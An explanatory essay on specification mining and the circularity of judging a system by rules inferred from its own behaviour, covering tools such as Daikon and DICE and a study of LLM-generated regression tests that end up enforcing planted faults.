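# Safety rules mined from the system they are meant to check

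## What it means to judge a system by rules taken from its own behaviour

Testing a system means comparing what it does with a standard for what it should do. People usually supply that standard as a requirement, a safety limit or a list of right answers. Specification mining, a family of software engineering techniques, takes less human effort because a program infers the rules from recordings of the system at work. Mined rules have several good uses, but using them to decide whether the same system is correct makes the check circular. A flaw in the system can pass into the rules, and the flawed behaviour then passes the check. Whether the check can still catch a flaw depends on how the miner works and how often the flaw appears.

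The system may be an ordinary program or a policy, which is anything that maps situations to actions or outputs, such as a controller, a game-playing network or a language model. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) explains that a neural network policy takes in an observation at each step and gives each available action a probability, and that the agent then takes the most probable action. A run leaves a trace, the recorded sequence of states, actions or calls. A specification states what the system must or must not do, precisely enough to check. An oracle is whatever decides whether a given output or run is correct.

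Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, write the oracle for a policy trained by trial and error as one step inside another:

O(x, π) = TC(exec(x, π))

The inner step starts the policy π in the situation x and records the trace. The outer step, the testing criterion TC, reads the trace and returns 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated spaceship that starts high above a planet with little fuel, where TC could require it to land without crashing or running out of fuel. A simulator can carry out the inner step for any policy, but somebody has to supply TC.

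### The oracle problem

A test needs an oracle, which is a way to tell whether the system did the right thing for a given input. Supplying one is often the hardest part of testing, and Barr, Harman and colleagues call this difficulty the oracle problem in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates it with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns "false". This is correct because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, but the oracle has to get that rule from somewhere.

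For leap years the fact is easy to find, but for most real programs nobody has worked out the right answers in advance, and sometimes nobody could. Barr and colleagues quote the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker on programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". Similarly, no one has a list of the correct paths for a robot crossing a busy hall.

Testers who lack a complete oracle use partial ones. A crash is wrong whatever the program is for, and a metamorphic relation, which states how the outputs for related inputs should relate, can expose a contradiction even when no one knows the right answer. When neither kind of check works, a person has to judge the output, which is slow and expensive.

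A full written specification would settle most of this, but most programs don't have one. Yang, Evans and colleagues, in *Perracotta*, add that existing specifications tend to stop matching the code as it changes, and that writing rules by hand about the order of events (a program that acquires a lock must later release it) is expensive, tedious and error-prone. Nimmer and Ernst (2002), in *Automatic Generation of Program Specifications*, say that few programmers write a specification before they start coding, and argue that getting one late is better than never having one. They compare this to chip manufacturing, where factories test finished processors to find out how fast each can run, and sell chips from the same batch at different rated speeds.

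A mined specification is like a chip's rated speed, which describes what the chip does but not whether the design was supposed to do better. Nimmer and Ernst acknowledge that their mined specifications describe what a program does, which may differ from what the programmer intended, and that no checker can measure the difference. They also note that some authors reserve the word "specification" for a description of intended behaviour written beforehand, and they invite those readers to substitute "description of program behavior" throughout. The substitution is worth keeping in mind because "the system satisfies its specification" sounds like an achievement in a way that "the system satisfies a description of its behaviour" does not.

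### A speed limit mined from a robot

In an invented example, a warehouse robot should stay below 1.0 metres per second near people, but nobody has written that rule in a form a computer can check. The owner has recordings of the robot passing people 1,000 times and a mining program to turn them into rules.

A strict miner keeps whatever always held. Nimmer and Ernst describe this scheme as it works in Daikon, a tool that mines rules from program runs. Daikon starts from a stock of candidate forms, among them ranges such as a ≤ x ≤ b, tests each candidate against the recorded values one at a time, and discards it at the first counterexample. (It also discards patterns that could easily be coincidence.) For an upper speed limit the result is simply the maximum:

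b = max(v₁, v₂, …, v₁₀₀₀)

If the robot's fastest pass was at 1.6 m/s, the miner returns the rule "at most 1.6 m/s". All 1,000 passes necessarily obey this rule, because its limit is the highest speed among them. A robot with a top speed of 5 m/s would also have obeyed its mined rule, because the limit would have been 5 m/s.

The obvious fix is to mine the rule from one set of runs and check it on another, so that the check can fail. Barr and colleagues formalise this arrangement, in which an oracle gathers likely rules from the first part of a record and enforces them on the rest. Suppose the owner records another 1,000 passes, nothing about the robot or the warehouse has changed, and no two passes tie for fastest. The fastest of all 2,000 passes is equally likely to fall in either batch, so the check has exactly a 50% chance of raising an alarm. That chance is the same whether the robot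 speeds every day or always moves slowly, so the alarm is unrelated to whether the robot is safe. A slow robot with a mined limit of 0.70 m/s would set it off at a harmless 0.71 m/s.

A tolerant miner instead keeps a candidate rule if the system obeyed it often enough. *Mining Quantified Temporal Rules* gives the general form of this test. A rule's confidence is the share of applicable cases that satisfy it, its support is the number of positive instances, and the user sets a minimum for each. Suppose the robot's owner asks for 95% confidence, and "at most 1.0 m/s" is among the candidates.

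| Passes above 1.0 m/s | Share obeying the rule | What the miner does | Passes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | keeps the rule | 20 |
| 50 | 95% | keeps the rule | 50 |
| 51 | 94.9% | drops the rule | 0 |
| 300 | 70% | drops the rule | 0 |

With 20 speeding passes, the miner recovers the right rule from imperfect evidence and identifies the violations. With 300, it drops that rule and keeps "at most 1.6 m/s" instead, so the speeding counts as normal. The change happens abruptly, at the fifty-first speeding pass.

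The 20 passes are a rare flaw that departs from the system's usual behaviour, while the 300 are a systematic flaw that is part of that behaviour. Only the threshold separates the two, regardless of how dangerous the speeding is. The miner also doesn't list what it has dropped, so an engineer might notice that the finished list contains no limit of 1.0 m/s only if they already expected to find one.

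Yang and colleagues built a tolerant miner because traces from large commercial programs contain bugs, and a strict miner would reject a correct rule over a single forgotten lock release. They explicitly assume that most realistic programs have already been seriously tested, so their main paths are right and the remaining bugs sit on paths that rarely run. This seems reasonable for mature software. But the earlier testing had its own oracles, and the miner relies on the common paths having been corrected against them. There is much less reason to assume that a policy's usual behaviour is right if it has no such history of testing.

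### What a pass is worth

Probabilities make the difference between a circular check and an independent one easy to measure. Suppose that experience with similar machines puts the chance that the robot is flawed at 20%. Bayes' rule gives the chance that it is still flawed after a pass:

P(flawed | pass) = P(pass | flawed) × 0.2 / [P(pass | flawed) × 0.2 + P(pass | sound) × 0.8]

Under the strict miner, sound and flawed robots both pass the check on their own recordings with probability 1, so the formula returns 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8), which is the 20% the owner started with. Repeating the check doesn't change this figure.

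Suppose an inspector who knows the 1.0 m/s limit checks the robots with a radar gun, and that this test catches 60% of flawed robots and passes all sound ones. If 20 of 100 robots are flawed, the inspector stops 12, and 8 of the 88 that pass are flawed, so the chance of a flaw after a pass is about 9%. A second, equally accurate test, with misses unrelated to those of the first, would lower that chance to about 4%. Although the inspector's test misses four flawed robots in ten, passing it is stronger evidence that a robot is sound than any number of passes against the mined limit.

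The tolerant miner falls in between. Suppose half of the 20 flawed robots speed rarely enough for the miner to keep the right rule. It flags those 10 and clears the other 90 robots, of which 10, or about 11%, are flawed. That is nearly as good as the inspector's result. But the flawed robots it clears are the ones that speed most often, each in more than 5% of its passes.

Philosophers have discussed a closely related argument. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum discusses Jonathan Vogel's example of a driver, Roxanne, who has never checked whether her fuel gauge works. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right this time. After many such readings, she infers that the gauge is reliable. Her reasoning is plainly faulty. Titelbaum writes, "If an investigation can't undermine a conclusion, it can't support it either," and Roxanne knew before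 she began that no reading would count against the gauge.

Roxanne could avoid the circularity by checking the tank with a dipstick. Titelbaum remarks that very little has been written about what makes such a check independent, and in practice independence comes in degrees. Mughal and Bilal rank three ways of testing a program against other programs by how much independence each assumes. Using a separately developed reference version assumes the most, comparing existing versions assumes less, and relying on agreement among several versions written by the same language model assumes the least. For the robot, the question is whether the error in the check could have the same cause as the error in the machine. For example, a second speed sensor doesn't help if both sensors take their calibration from the same faulty file.

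The philosopher Mayo treats the same idea as a matter of degree in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). A claim has passed a severe test to the extent that the test would probably have found flaws if there were any. For a flawed robot, that probability is 0.6 with the inspector and zero with the strict miner. Mayo also distinguishes between a claim being probable and being well tested. The robot is 80% likely to be sound before the circular check and equally likely afterwards, because the check has not tested it.

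### Three uses of a mined rule

None of this makes "at most 1.6 m/s" a bad rule. It depends on what the owner does with it.

Someone may use a mined rule to describe the system. As a report on 1,000 passes, the rule is true and rather useful. A safety officer who knows that the limit is 1.0 will see at once that the robot has been speeding, which the same rule would hide if it were used to judge the robot. The officer can see this because her knowledge of the limit does not come from the robot. Nimmer and Ernst propose something similar for programs. If the code is correct or nearly so, the mined specification will be close to what the programmer wanted, and the programmer can correct the rest. But human review can be unreliable. Barr and colleagues report a study in which people misjudged half of the incorrect rules that Daikon had mined from a set of Java programs.

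The rule can also detect later change. Suppose the owner freezes the rule today and installs new software tomorrow. If the robot then moves at 1.9 m/s near a person, the alarm shows that the update has altered the robot's behaviour. Programmers call this regression testing, and as Barr and colleagues point out, it assumes that the previous version can serve as the oracle for whatever should stay the same. This use of the rule isn't circular, because it tests whether the update left the old behaviour alone, and the old behaviour is the right standard for that even if it was flawed.

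Such a test cannot find a fault that was already present when the test was made. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, distinguish hardening tests, which guard against future regressions, from catching tests, which find faults in the change under review. They argue that decades of work on automatic test generation have concentrated on hardening tests and fallen into the "Regression Only Trap". Because a generated test must pass on the current code, it cannot catch bugs introduced by the current change or older ones. The approach appeals to toolmakers because the rule "keep doing what you did before" gives them a ready-made oracle.

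Using rules mined from a system to certify that the same system is correct is circular. *Specification Inference for Evolving Systems* (2023) defines a program specification as a set of assertions that are valid in every execution of the program, and also presents inferred specifications as an oracle that can separate intended behaviour from unintended. These two statements conflict, because an assertion that holds in every execution also holds in the faulty ones. Such an assertion can separate usual behaviour from unusual, but this separates right from wrong only if the system is usually right, which is what the certificate was supposed to establish.

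Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would cite to defend any oracle's verdict. The inspector with the radar gun can cite the safety limit, but an owner who certifies the robot against "at most 1.6 m/s" can cite only the robot's own behaviour, which is where that rule came from.

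## Rules mined from program runs

A program that uses a software library has to call the library's functions in an acceptable order. *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) describes a tool that infers this order from recordings of running programs. The paper's running example is a server that communicates through a socket, the operating system's handle for a network connection. The server must create the socket, bind it to an address, listen, accept each incoming connection, read from and write to it, close it, and finally close the original socket. In the sample code, one rarely taken branch returns early and never closes the socket. Ordinary runs don't contain this mistake, so the tool can learn the right order from them, and a verifier that examines every path through the code can then use that order to find the bad branch.

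This only works if programs usually get the order right. Ammons and colleagues explicitly assume that a working program is "well enough debugged to reveal strong hints of correct protocols". The project's web page, *Specification Mining*, summarizes this as "Common behavior is correct behavior."

Ammons and colleagues also show why a miner needs an assumption of this kind. Suppose it must take a set of unlabelled recordings, some of which may contain bugs, and find a state machine that generates exactly the correct sequences. This problem is unsolvable because nothing in it connects the recordings to correctness, and the same set is a valid input whatever the correct sequences are. They supply the connection by assuming that correct sequences are probable and incorrect ones improbable.

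### From calls to a state machine

The tool first wraps each library function so that every call logs its name, arguments and return value. It then links calls that share a value. For example, if the call that creates a socket returns the number 7, and a later call binds socket 7 to an address, the two calls concern the same object. For this step, an expert must list, once for each library, which arguments change an object's state and which only depend on it.

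The user also picks a call of interest, such as the one that accepts a connection. The tool gathers the linked calls near each occurrence into a short scenario and replaces the numbers with standard names, so connections 8 and 10 produce the same text. A learning program arranges the scenarios as a tree and merges points that have similar likely continuations. The result is a state machine with a count on each transition. The merging also makes the machine accept sequences that never occurred in the recordings, such as a longer run of reads and writes.

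Next the tool calculates how likely a run is to use each transition at all, and removes the transitions that fall below a cutoff. It can't use raw counts for this. If a machine has a busy loop, the transitions inside the loop might each occur 10,000 times while those into and out of it occur 5 times each. Every run has to enter and leave the loop, so deleting the transitions with low counts would cut the loop off from the rest of the machine. The method is the same as the tolerant miner's, with the threshold applied to steps in a sequence. Finally the tool discards the counts and gives the machine to a person to inspect. That person can't see what the tool deleted or how close the remaining transitions came to deletion.

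### What happened with the X11 programs

Ammons and colleagues tried the tool on programs for X11, a windowing system for Unix computers. They chose a rule about copying and pasting because a manual of conventions already stated it in English. Under this rule, a program that claims ownership of the selected text must pass along the timestamp of the event that prompted the claim.

The miner failed to find the rule when trained on all the programs together, because several of them broke it. An expert then mined a machine from one program, checked it, and ran the next program's recording against it. The expert added recordings that passed to the training set. When one failed, the expert read the scenarios responsible and decided whether the program or the machine was at fault.

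Of the 16 programs, one supplied the starting machine and four passed without inspection. The other 11 raised alarms:

| Cause of the alarm | Programs |
|---|---|
| The mined rule was still too narrow | 6 |
| The program broke the manual's rule harmlessly | 3 |
| The program had a real bug | 2 |

The three harmless cases were programs that used the selection mechanism for a communication protocol of their own, which showed that the manual should say where its rule applies. The expert also had to trim the machine by hand because there were too few recordings for automatic trimming. The expert kept 12 of the 27 states. Ammons and colleagues later compared these choices with those the tool would have made, and they differed on five states. The finished machine had six states and nine transitions and closely matched the manual's rule.

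The prototype did well to find two real bugs and a gap in the documentation. But an alarm showed only that a program differed from the earlier ones, and the expert needed the manual to tell the six narrow rules from the two bugs. Someone without the manual could have treated all 11 alarms as signs of a narrow rule and added every recording to the training set. The miner would then have had the same mixture it had already failed to learn from. The tool did save reading time, since the expert could skip four recordings and go straight to the suspicious parts of the others.

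### Deviation as evidence of error

When the evidence includes flawed code, the flaws may be detectable because they stand out from the rest. Engler, Chen and colleagues (2001) used this idea to build checkers for operating systems in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*. They mined source code rather than recordings, so they could examine code they could not run, such as drivers for hardware they did not own. Their method starts by inferring the programmer's beliefs from the code.

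Code sometimes shows for certain what its programmer believed. One Linux driver tested whether a pointer named "card" was null, meaning that it pointed to nothing, and if it was, followed the pointer. The programmer cannot have been right both times, so we can tell there is an error without knowing what the code was meant to do. The check doesn't depend on how common the mistake is, so if every driver in Linux made it, the checker would flag them all. It can do this because the rule against following null pointers was built into it, not mined from Linux.

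Most rules offer no such contradiction. If code takes a lock and then changes a variable, the programmer may believe that the lock protects the variable, or the two may have met by chance. For these cases Engler and colleagues count. Suppose the code uses the variable in n places and holds the lock in e of them. They score the rule by how far the observed share lies above an expected share p₀, measured in standard errors:

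z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Typically, p₀ is set to 0.9. For a rule that the code obeys in 990 of 1,000 places, the numerator is 0.99 − 0.9 = 0.09 and the denominator is about 0.0095, which gives a score of about 9.5. The ten exceptions then go near the top of the list of suspected bugs.

| Places that obey the rule | Share | z |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 1.1 |
| 99 of 100 | 99% | 3.0 |
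| 990 of 1,000 | 99% | 9.5 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 0 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 50% | −42.2 |
| 10 of 1,000 | 1% | −93.8 |

A rule scores higher when the code follows it more consistently and in more places, so 990 of 1,000 beats 99 of 100. A rule that the code follows in 500 of 1,000 places scores −42. That rule may be correct and have 500 violations, but an engineer who reads the list from the top will give up long before reaching it, so in practice it goes unreported.

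Engler and colleagues first used a fixed threshold to decide which rules to believe, but the results depended too much on where they set it. Ranking the errors instead makes the change less abrupt. In the warehouse robot example, the rule "at most 1.0 m/s" was dropped under a 95% threshold when 51 of 1,000 passes were speeding, but it would still score 5.2 under ranking. With 300 speeding passes it would score −21, so ranking helps with borderline cases but does little when a flaw is common.

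The bottom row of the table is worse than a missed bug because correct code is reported as suspect. Engler and colleagues advise ranking the opposite of each rule as well, since it is often useful too. Suppose a variable needs the lock, but 990 of the 1,000 places that use it access it without the lock. The opposite rule, that code should use this variable without the lock, scores 9.5, and the ten correct places are listed as suspected bugs.

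Engler and colleagues answer this worry by saying that programmers are usually right, and that if they aren't, "we have much bigger concerns than a few concurrency bugs". That was a fair reply for Linux in 2001. Their checkers found hundreds of errors in Linux and OpenBSD, another operating system. They sent nearly all of these to the main developers, and many led to immediate corrections. The corrections are better evidence than any z score, because the developers could judge each report by what they knew about the system.

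The same paper includes a partial remedy. A lock has to protect something, so if no variable reaches a reasonably high score for a given lock, either the analysis has misunderstood the code or the program has a serious set of errors. This check can expose a flaw that most places in the code share because it uses outside knowledge of what locks are for.

### The odd permission out

The same reasoning also applies to access control policies, the rules that decide who may do what with a computer's files. A policy permits or denies each request. Hwang, Xie and colleagues mine regularities from the policy's own decisions and flag the exceptions for a person to inspect (*Mining Likely Properties of Access Control Policies via Association Rule Mining*, 2010).

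Their example is a university grading system with internal and external grades. Faculty and lecturers may assign and view both kinds. Teaching assistants should be able to assign and view internal grades, but their rule has "receive" by mistake in place of "view". The policy allows a role to assign a type of grade in five cases, and in four of them the same role may not receive that type. The miner therefore produces a candidate rule, with 80% confidence, that whoever may assign a grade may not receive it. The only exception is the teaching assistants' faulty permission.

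If the same typing error were also in the rules for faculty and lecturers, all five combinations that permit assigning would also permit receiving. The miner would then report with 100% confidence that whoever may assign a grade may receive it, leaving no exceptions to inspect. Worse, it would also report that whoever may receive a grade may assign it, because five of the seven combinations that permit receiving would also permit assigning. That is 71%, above the 65% cutoff that Hwang and colleagues use in the example. The exceptions to this second rule would be students and family members, who are correctly allowed to receive external grades but not assign them.

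The researchers planted faults in four policies of up to 306 rules. For faults that reversed a rule's decision, the method caught 62.3% on average, against 25.9% for an earlier method that learned its properties with a decision tree. It also flagged fewer requests for people to read, about 22 per faulty policy compared with 49. The method discards any property with more than a set number of exceptions, on the reasoning that a mostly correct policy won't have many faults. But each faulty policy contained exactly one fault, so the experiment tested only the situation that suits the method.

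An exception to a mined rule can also be correct. In a policy for a conference reviewing system, permission to write something came with permission to read it in 41 of 44 cases. In one of the three exceptions, members could write their passwords but not read them, which is sensible for a password. Hwang and colleagues separated faults from false alarms automatically by comparing each faulty policy with its original, which they assumed to be correct. An administrator with a real policy has no such original, so they must know what the permissions ought to be.

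### Trusting some code more than other code

Counting treats every line of code as equally reliable evidence of the rules. In *Specification Mining with Few False Positives*, Le Goues and Weimer (2009) argue that this is a mistake. They compare mining to learning English grammar from high school students' essays, where it would be better to study the essays that passed.

Le Goues and Weimer wanted to reduce the number of false rules that miners produce. They looked for rules of the form "b must follow a", such as closing a file after opening it. On seven Java programs, a miner that followed Engler's method produced 13 real rules and 2,508 false ones, and a person would have had to separate them. Le Goues and Weimer therefore gave more weight to evidence from code that showed signs of careful work. They measured how often programmers had changed the code, how readable it was, how likely each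 path was to run, and whether someone had copied and pasted it. Copying matters because ten pasted copies of a fragment are evidence of only one programmer's decision.

They fitted the weights to rules that people had already labelled as real or false in earlier work. The estimated frequency of a path was the most informative measure. The share of a project's changes made by a line's last author, which they had expected to matter, had no detectable effect.

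A version of the miner tuned to avoid false rules reported 20 real ones and one false one, a false positive rate of 5%. Those rules located 265 violations in over 800,000 lines of code. This version found fewer real rules than an older miner by Weimer and a colleague, which had found 68 in the same programs, along with 567 false ones. In a separate test, the older miner was given only the most trustworthy 60% of its traces and still found 75 real rules, as many as with the full set. When a random 40% of traces were discarded instead, it found 56.

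These results strongly support the view that careless code is poor evidence, but we learn much less from them about mistakes that careful programmers share. Such a mistake would appear in stable, readable, frequently run code, so the weighting would count it more heavily than before. Le Goues and Weimer say frequently run paths are valuable because they are well tested, so the weighting relies on earlier testing, just as Yang and colleagues' miner does.

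### Breaking a rule to see whether it matters

A more direct approach is to experiment on the program. In *Testing Mined Specifications*, Gabel and Su (2012) assume that a true rule is one the program needs in order to work correctly. If they can break the rule and the program still works, the rule was a coincidence.

Suppose a miner proposes that a program must call function A before function B. One tool tests this rule by altering the program so that it stores the call to A, runs B, and then carries out A. The tool delays as few calls as possible, for as short a time as possible, to avoid disturbing anything else. It then runs the program's tests. One proposed rule required a compiler test object to be reset before use. Delaying the reset made the program crash, so the rule was kept. Another rule was based on code that always set a file's "archive" attribute before its "symbolic link" attribute.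 It was rejected because swapping the two changed nothing that the tests could detect.

Gabel and Su tested 7,848 mined rules from ten Java programs with this procedure. They showed 4,303 of them, or 55%, to be unnecessary. They checked a random 25 of these by hand and agreed with the tool each time. They judged another 737 rules likely to be true. The tool rejected the rest on weaker grounds, either because it could not break the rule or because the program crashed before the experiment had properly begun. Many of the 737 would be hard to find by reading code. In the search engine Lucene, for example, saving changes to an index after closing it corrupts the index without any error message.

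The experiment removes coincidences far better than counting does, but it needs a way to decide whether the altered program still works. Gabel and Su acknowledge that a perfect judgement would require the complete specification they are trying to mine. Their tool accepts tests from the user. If the user provides none, it runs the original program on random inputs, assumes the results are correct, and compares the altered program's results with them.

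With that default, rules are again checked against the program they came from. Suppose a shop's contract says to add 20% tax to the price and then subtract a $10 voucher, so a customer should pay $110 for a $100 item. The program subtracts the voucher first and charges $108. A miner proposes the rule "subtract the voucher before adding tax", and the tool tests it by reversing the order. The altered program charges the correct $110, but the test fails because the recorded answer is $108. The tool then reports that the wrong order is probably a true rule. It would have reached the opposite verdict if the user had supplied a single test with the right total.

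### Searching for runs that contradict the rules

Another weakness of mined rules is that they depend on which runs were recorded. If the recordings only show people adding items to a list one at a time, a miner may produce the rule that a list stays empty until someone calls the function "push". But a user could also call "pushAll", which adds several items at once.

*Adversarial Specification Mining* (Kang and Lo, 2020) presents DICE, a tool that searches for such cases. DICE begins with a strict miner for rules about the order of calls, which needs only one recording in support of a rule. It then makes each rule a target for a program that generates tests by a kind of artificial evolution. A test scores best if it breaks the rule, next best if it exercises the rule without breaking it, and worst if it involves neither of the rule's calls. The generator keeps and varies the best tests.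 No test can break a true rule, so DICE abandons a target after 100 generations without success. It deletes the rules it broke and builds a state machine from the remaining rules and the old and new recordings.

The search corrects an unrepresentative sample by producing the unusual runs that the original tests left out. The pushAll case is a typical improvement. But the new runs come from the same system, and DICE must separate unusual correct uses from misuses. Kang and Lo discard calls that throw an exception and runs that appear to leave a file or connection open, and they count everything else as correct use.

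Suppose a program for bank accounts should refuse withdrawals from a closed account. The original tests never try one, so the strict miner records the rule "no withdrawal after closing", which happens to be correct. If the program is sound, an attempted withdrawal throws an exception and DICE leaves it out of the evidence. If the program is flawed and pays out the money without an exception, the search can find that run, count it as correct use and delete the rule. The new state machine then permits the withdrawal. A more thorough search finds more of these silent flaws, and each one becomes part of the specification.

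This is not a drawback for some purposes. Kang and Lo used their state machines to guide a tool that sends unusual sequences of messages to a file transfer server, and reached more of the server's code than before. This task requires a description of what the server actually accepts, including its mistakes.

### A recent miner and its yardstick

Language models have made it easier to generate program runs to mine. *Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) mines rules for the commands that people type into a Unix terminal or combine into scripts, such as "rm", which deletes files. A language model reads the command's manual and converts it into a formal list of options and argument types. An ordinary program then generates combinations of up to four options and pairs them with different states of the file system, in which, for example, the file exists, is missing, or is a directory.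 For "rm" alone, this gives more than 8.7 million configurations. The system runs the command in a sandbox, records its requests to the operating system and the changes to the files, and derives rules from the record. One rule is that "rm" with no options, given an ordinary file, removes it and reports success.

Lamprou and colleagues compared Caruca's specifications with handwritten ones for four existing tools, two that speed up scripts and two that find bugs in them. Caruca's were correct for 59 of 60 commands and included some constraints that the handwritten ones lacked.

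The handwritten specifications are an outside standard for checking whether Caruca describes the commands accurately, but the comparison doesn't test whether the commands do what their manuals promise. Caruca takes only the form of the options from the manual and learns the behaviour from the runs. If a command's behaviour contradicted its manual, the mined rule would match the behaviour.

That is the right choice for the tools that use these rules. Shseer, one of the two bug finders, checks scripts that call "rm", and a script's author needs to know what "rm" will actually do to the files. Shseer applies rules mined from "rm" to a different program, the script, so a careless script can fail the check. If the developers of "rm" used the same rules to look for faults in the version that Caruca had run, they would miss any fault that had shown up in those runs, because the rules would describe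 it as normal behaviour.

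## Tests that a language model writes from the code they test

Programmers often use regression tests to check a program against its own past behaviour. A test runs a piece of code on one input and compares the output with an expected one. A regression test takes its expected output from the current code, so it fails if a later change alters that output. It is in effect a mined rule about a single input. Regression tests are a sound way to detect change, but people also read a long list of passing tests as a sign that the code is right. Using regression tests this way is circular, because the expected outputs come from the code being judged.

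Programs have written tests from the code they test for years. According to the manual of Randoop (2024), a test generator for Java, the tool picks a method, chooses arguments from values that earlier tests produced, runs the call, and records the outcome as the expected behaviour. In the manual's example, a test creates an empty set and checks that searching it for 100 returns "false". That is correct, but if the code had wrongly returned "true", Randoop would have recorded "true" as the expected result. Randoop also treats an exception, a signal that ends a call early, as correct by default, because it has no way to determine which inputs a method should accept.

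Randoop does have a few built-in rules that hold for any Java program, for example that every object must equal itself. One of its tests used this rule to expose a fault in OpenJDK, a standard version of Java, by constructing a set that was not equal to itself. But general rules like this one can't tell whether a shop has charged the right price. EvoSuite, another Java tool, searches for inputs that exercise as much of the code as possible, and it too assumes that the current code is correct, as Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) explain in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*

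Language models can use names and comments, and they were trained on a great deal of other code, so they may be able to work out what a function should return without running it. Whether that helps depends partly on how the surrounding tool uses the tests they write.

### How a generator throws away the tests that find faults

Most of these tools work in roughly the same way:

1. The tool gives the model the code, often with the latest change marked.
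2. The model writes a test, including the output it expects.
3. The tool runs the test on that code.
4. If the test fails, the tool sends the error message back and the model revises the test.
5. The tool keeps the test once it passes, and discards it if it still fails after a set number of attempts.

In the earlier shop example, the contract sets a price of $110 but the program charges $108. The model may work out the right price and write a test that expects $110. The test then fails, the tool reports that the program returned 108, and the model changes the expected value to match. The first version of the test had found the fault, but the tool treated the failure as a mistake in the test. The revised version is a fault-enforcing test, which passes on the faulty code and fails once somebody fixes it.

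Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, ran tools including CoverAgent and CoverUp on faulty code written by people. They found that the design of such tools can lead them to accept tests that validate a bug and reject tests that reveal it. A developer whose test fails would instead ask whether the code or the test is wrong.

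The pass rule exists because models write many wrong tests, which would fill a test suite with false alarms. The rule removes these tests, but it also removes every test that exposes a fault.

### Planted faults in three Python projects

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this process enforces a fault. They used 145 accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) from SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They treated the resulting code as correct, then planted faults in it with small mechanical edits, such as replacing one arithmetic operator with another or changing a constant.

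The researchers made 60,780 edits. They kept an edit only if the project's own tests still passed, because otherwise the developers would have noticed the fault before accepting the change. The edit also had to make a detectable difference to the program's behaviour, which some edits don't. To check this, they showed a language model both versions and gave it eight attempts to write a test that passed on the correct code and failed on the edited code. The two filters left 17,538 faults.

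For each of these, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model made by Anthropic, received the code from before the pull request and the faulty code from after it, but never the correct version. It wrote a test for the changed lines and had up to six turns to make it pass. The researchers ran the final test on both the faulty and the correct code, which gives four possible results:

| Class of test | On the faulty code | On the correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
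|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | fails | passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | passes | fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | passes | passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | fails | fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |
| Number of tests | | | 3,483 | 3,355 | 9,578 |

Fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones by at least 3.5 to 1 in each project. Even this ratio somewhat overstates the tools' performance, because an ordinary generator would have discarded all 626 fault-revealing tests. The researchers could count them only because they kept tests that still failed after the sixth turn. Among the tests that a generator would have kept, the fault-enforcing share rises to 21% in SciPy, 11% in Qiskit and 29% in pandas.

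These percentages apply only to code that contains a fault, so they don't measure how many of all generated tests would be harmful. They also vary a lot between pull requests. In 92 of the 145, at least one planted fault led to a fault-enforcing test. The 95% interval for SciPy's 16.9% is 8.4% to 26.2%.

In one example, a fault was planted in SciPy pull request 20284. The code checks whether the caller has left out the optimizer, a routine that searches for the best value, and the fault inverts this check, so a call with the default settings raises an error when it should work. The generated test states that this call must raise an error, so it passes and enters the test suite. A programmer would probably have suspected the code at once, because a function should not fail when someone uses its defaults. When somebody later corrects the check, the test fails, and that person has to find out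 whether they have broken something.

Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an exception, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing ones. Randoop's default has the same weakness, because a crash caused by a fault looks just like a deliberate refusal of bad input. But exceptions don't explain the whole result. When Charoosaei and colleagues left them out, fault-enforcing tests were still 2.6 to 4.3 times as common as fault-revealing ones.

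### What later development does to these tests

Charoosaei and colleagues checked whether such tests disappear as developers rewrite code and add their own tests. They followed 2,480 pairs, each a fault and its fault-enforcing test, through the projects' real later changes. At each later pull request, they planted the same fault again and reran the test.

| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
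| Test still enforces the fault at the end | 85.5% | 82.8% | 90.9% |
| Developers rewrote the faulty code | 14.3% | 17.2% | 8.7% |
| A developer's test failed on the fault at some point | 36.3% | 6.1% | 7.6% |

The researchers followed pairs for a median of four to nine months, depending on the project. In that time, only seven of the 2,480 tests began to detect their fault. All seven were in pandas, and in each case new code nearby happened to crash on the faulty value.

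The first row partly reflects the design of the experiment, because the researchers kept putting the fault back, whereas in a real project a user might have reported it. The result still shows that ordinary development seldom removes tests that enforce a fault by accident. The developers' tests are also at a disadvantage, because the experiment used only faults that the existing tests had missed. The last row therefore shows how much protection later work on the projects added, which was very little in Qiskit and pandas.

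In another simulation, the researchers let faults build up in one codebase, adding at most one per pull request until the longest histories contained 21 to 24 at once. They describe this as a deliberately adverse stress test. At the end, generated tests still enforced 83% to 92% of the faults. The developers' tests caught 30% of the faults in SciPy, 14% in Qiskit and 21% in pandas. Some of these tests failed only when all the faults were present, so the researchers could not tell which fault caused the failure. If every such failure counted as a catch, the figures would rise to at most 57%, 34% and 41%.

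The study has important limits. The researchers created faults by making mechanical edits to code, but real programmers make other kinds of mistakes, such as misunderstanding what a function is for. Many of the fault-revealing tests they checked by hand involved obvious and unrealistic edits, so the true share of fault-revealing tests may be even lower. They used only one small generator model and assumed that developers accept generated tests without reading them. A careful reviewer might well have rejected the SciPy test above, so the results describe projects that merge such tests unread. The researchers say this is common when people let a model do most of the programming.

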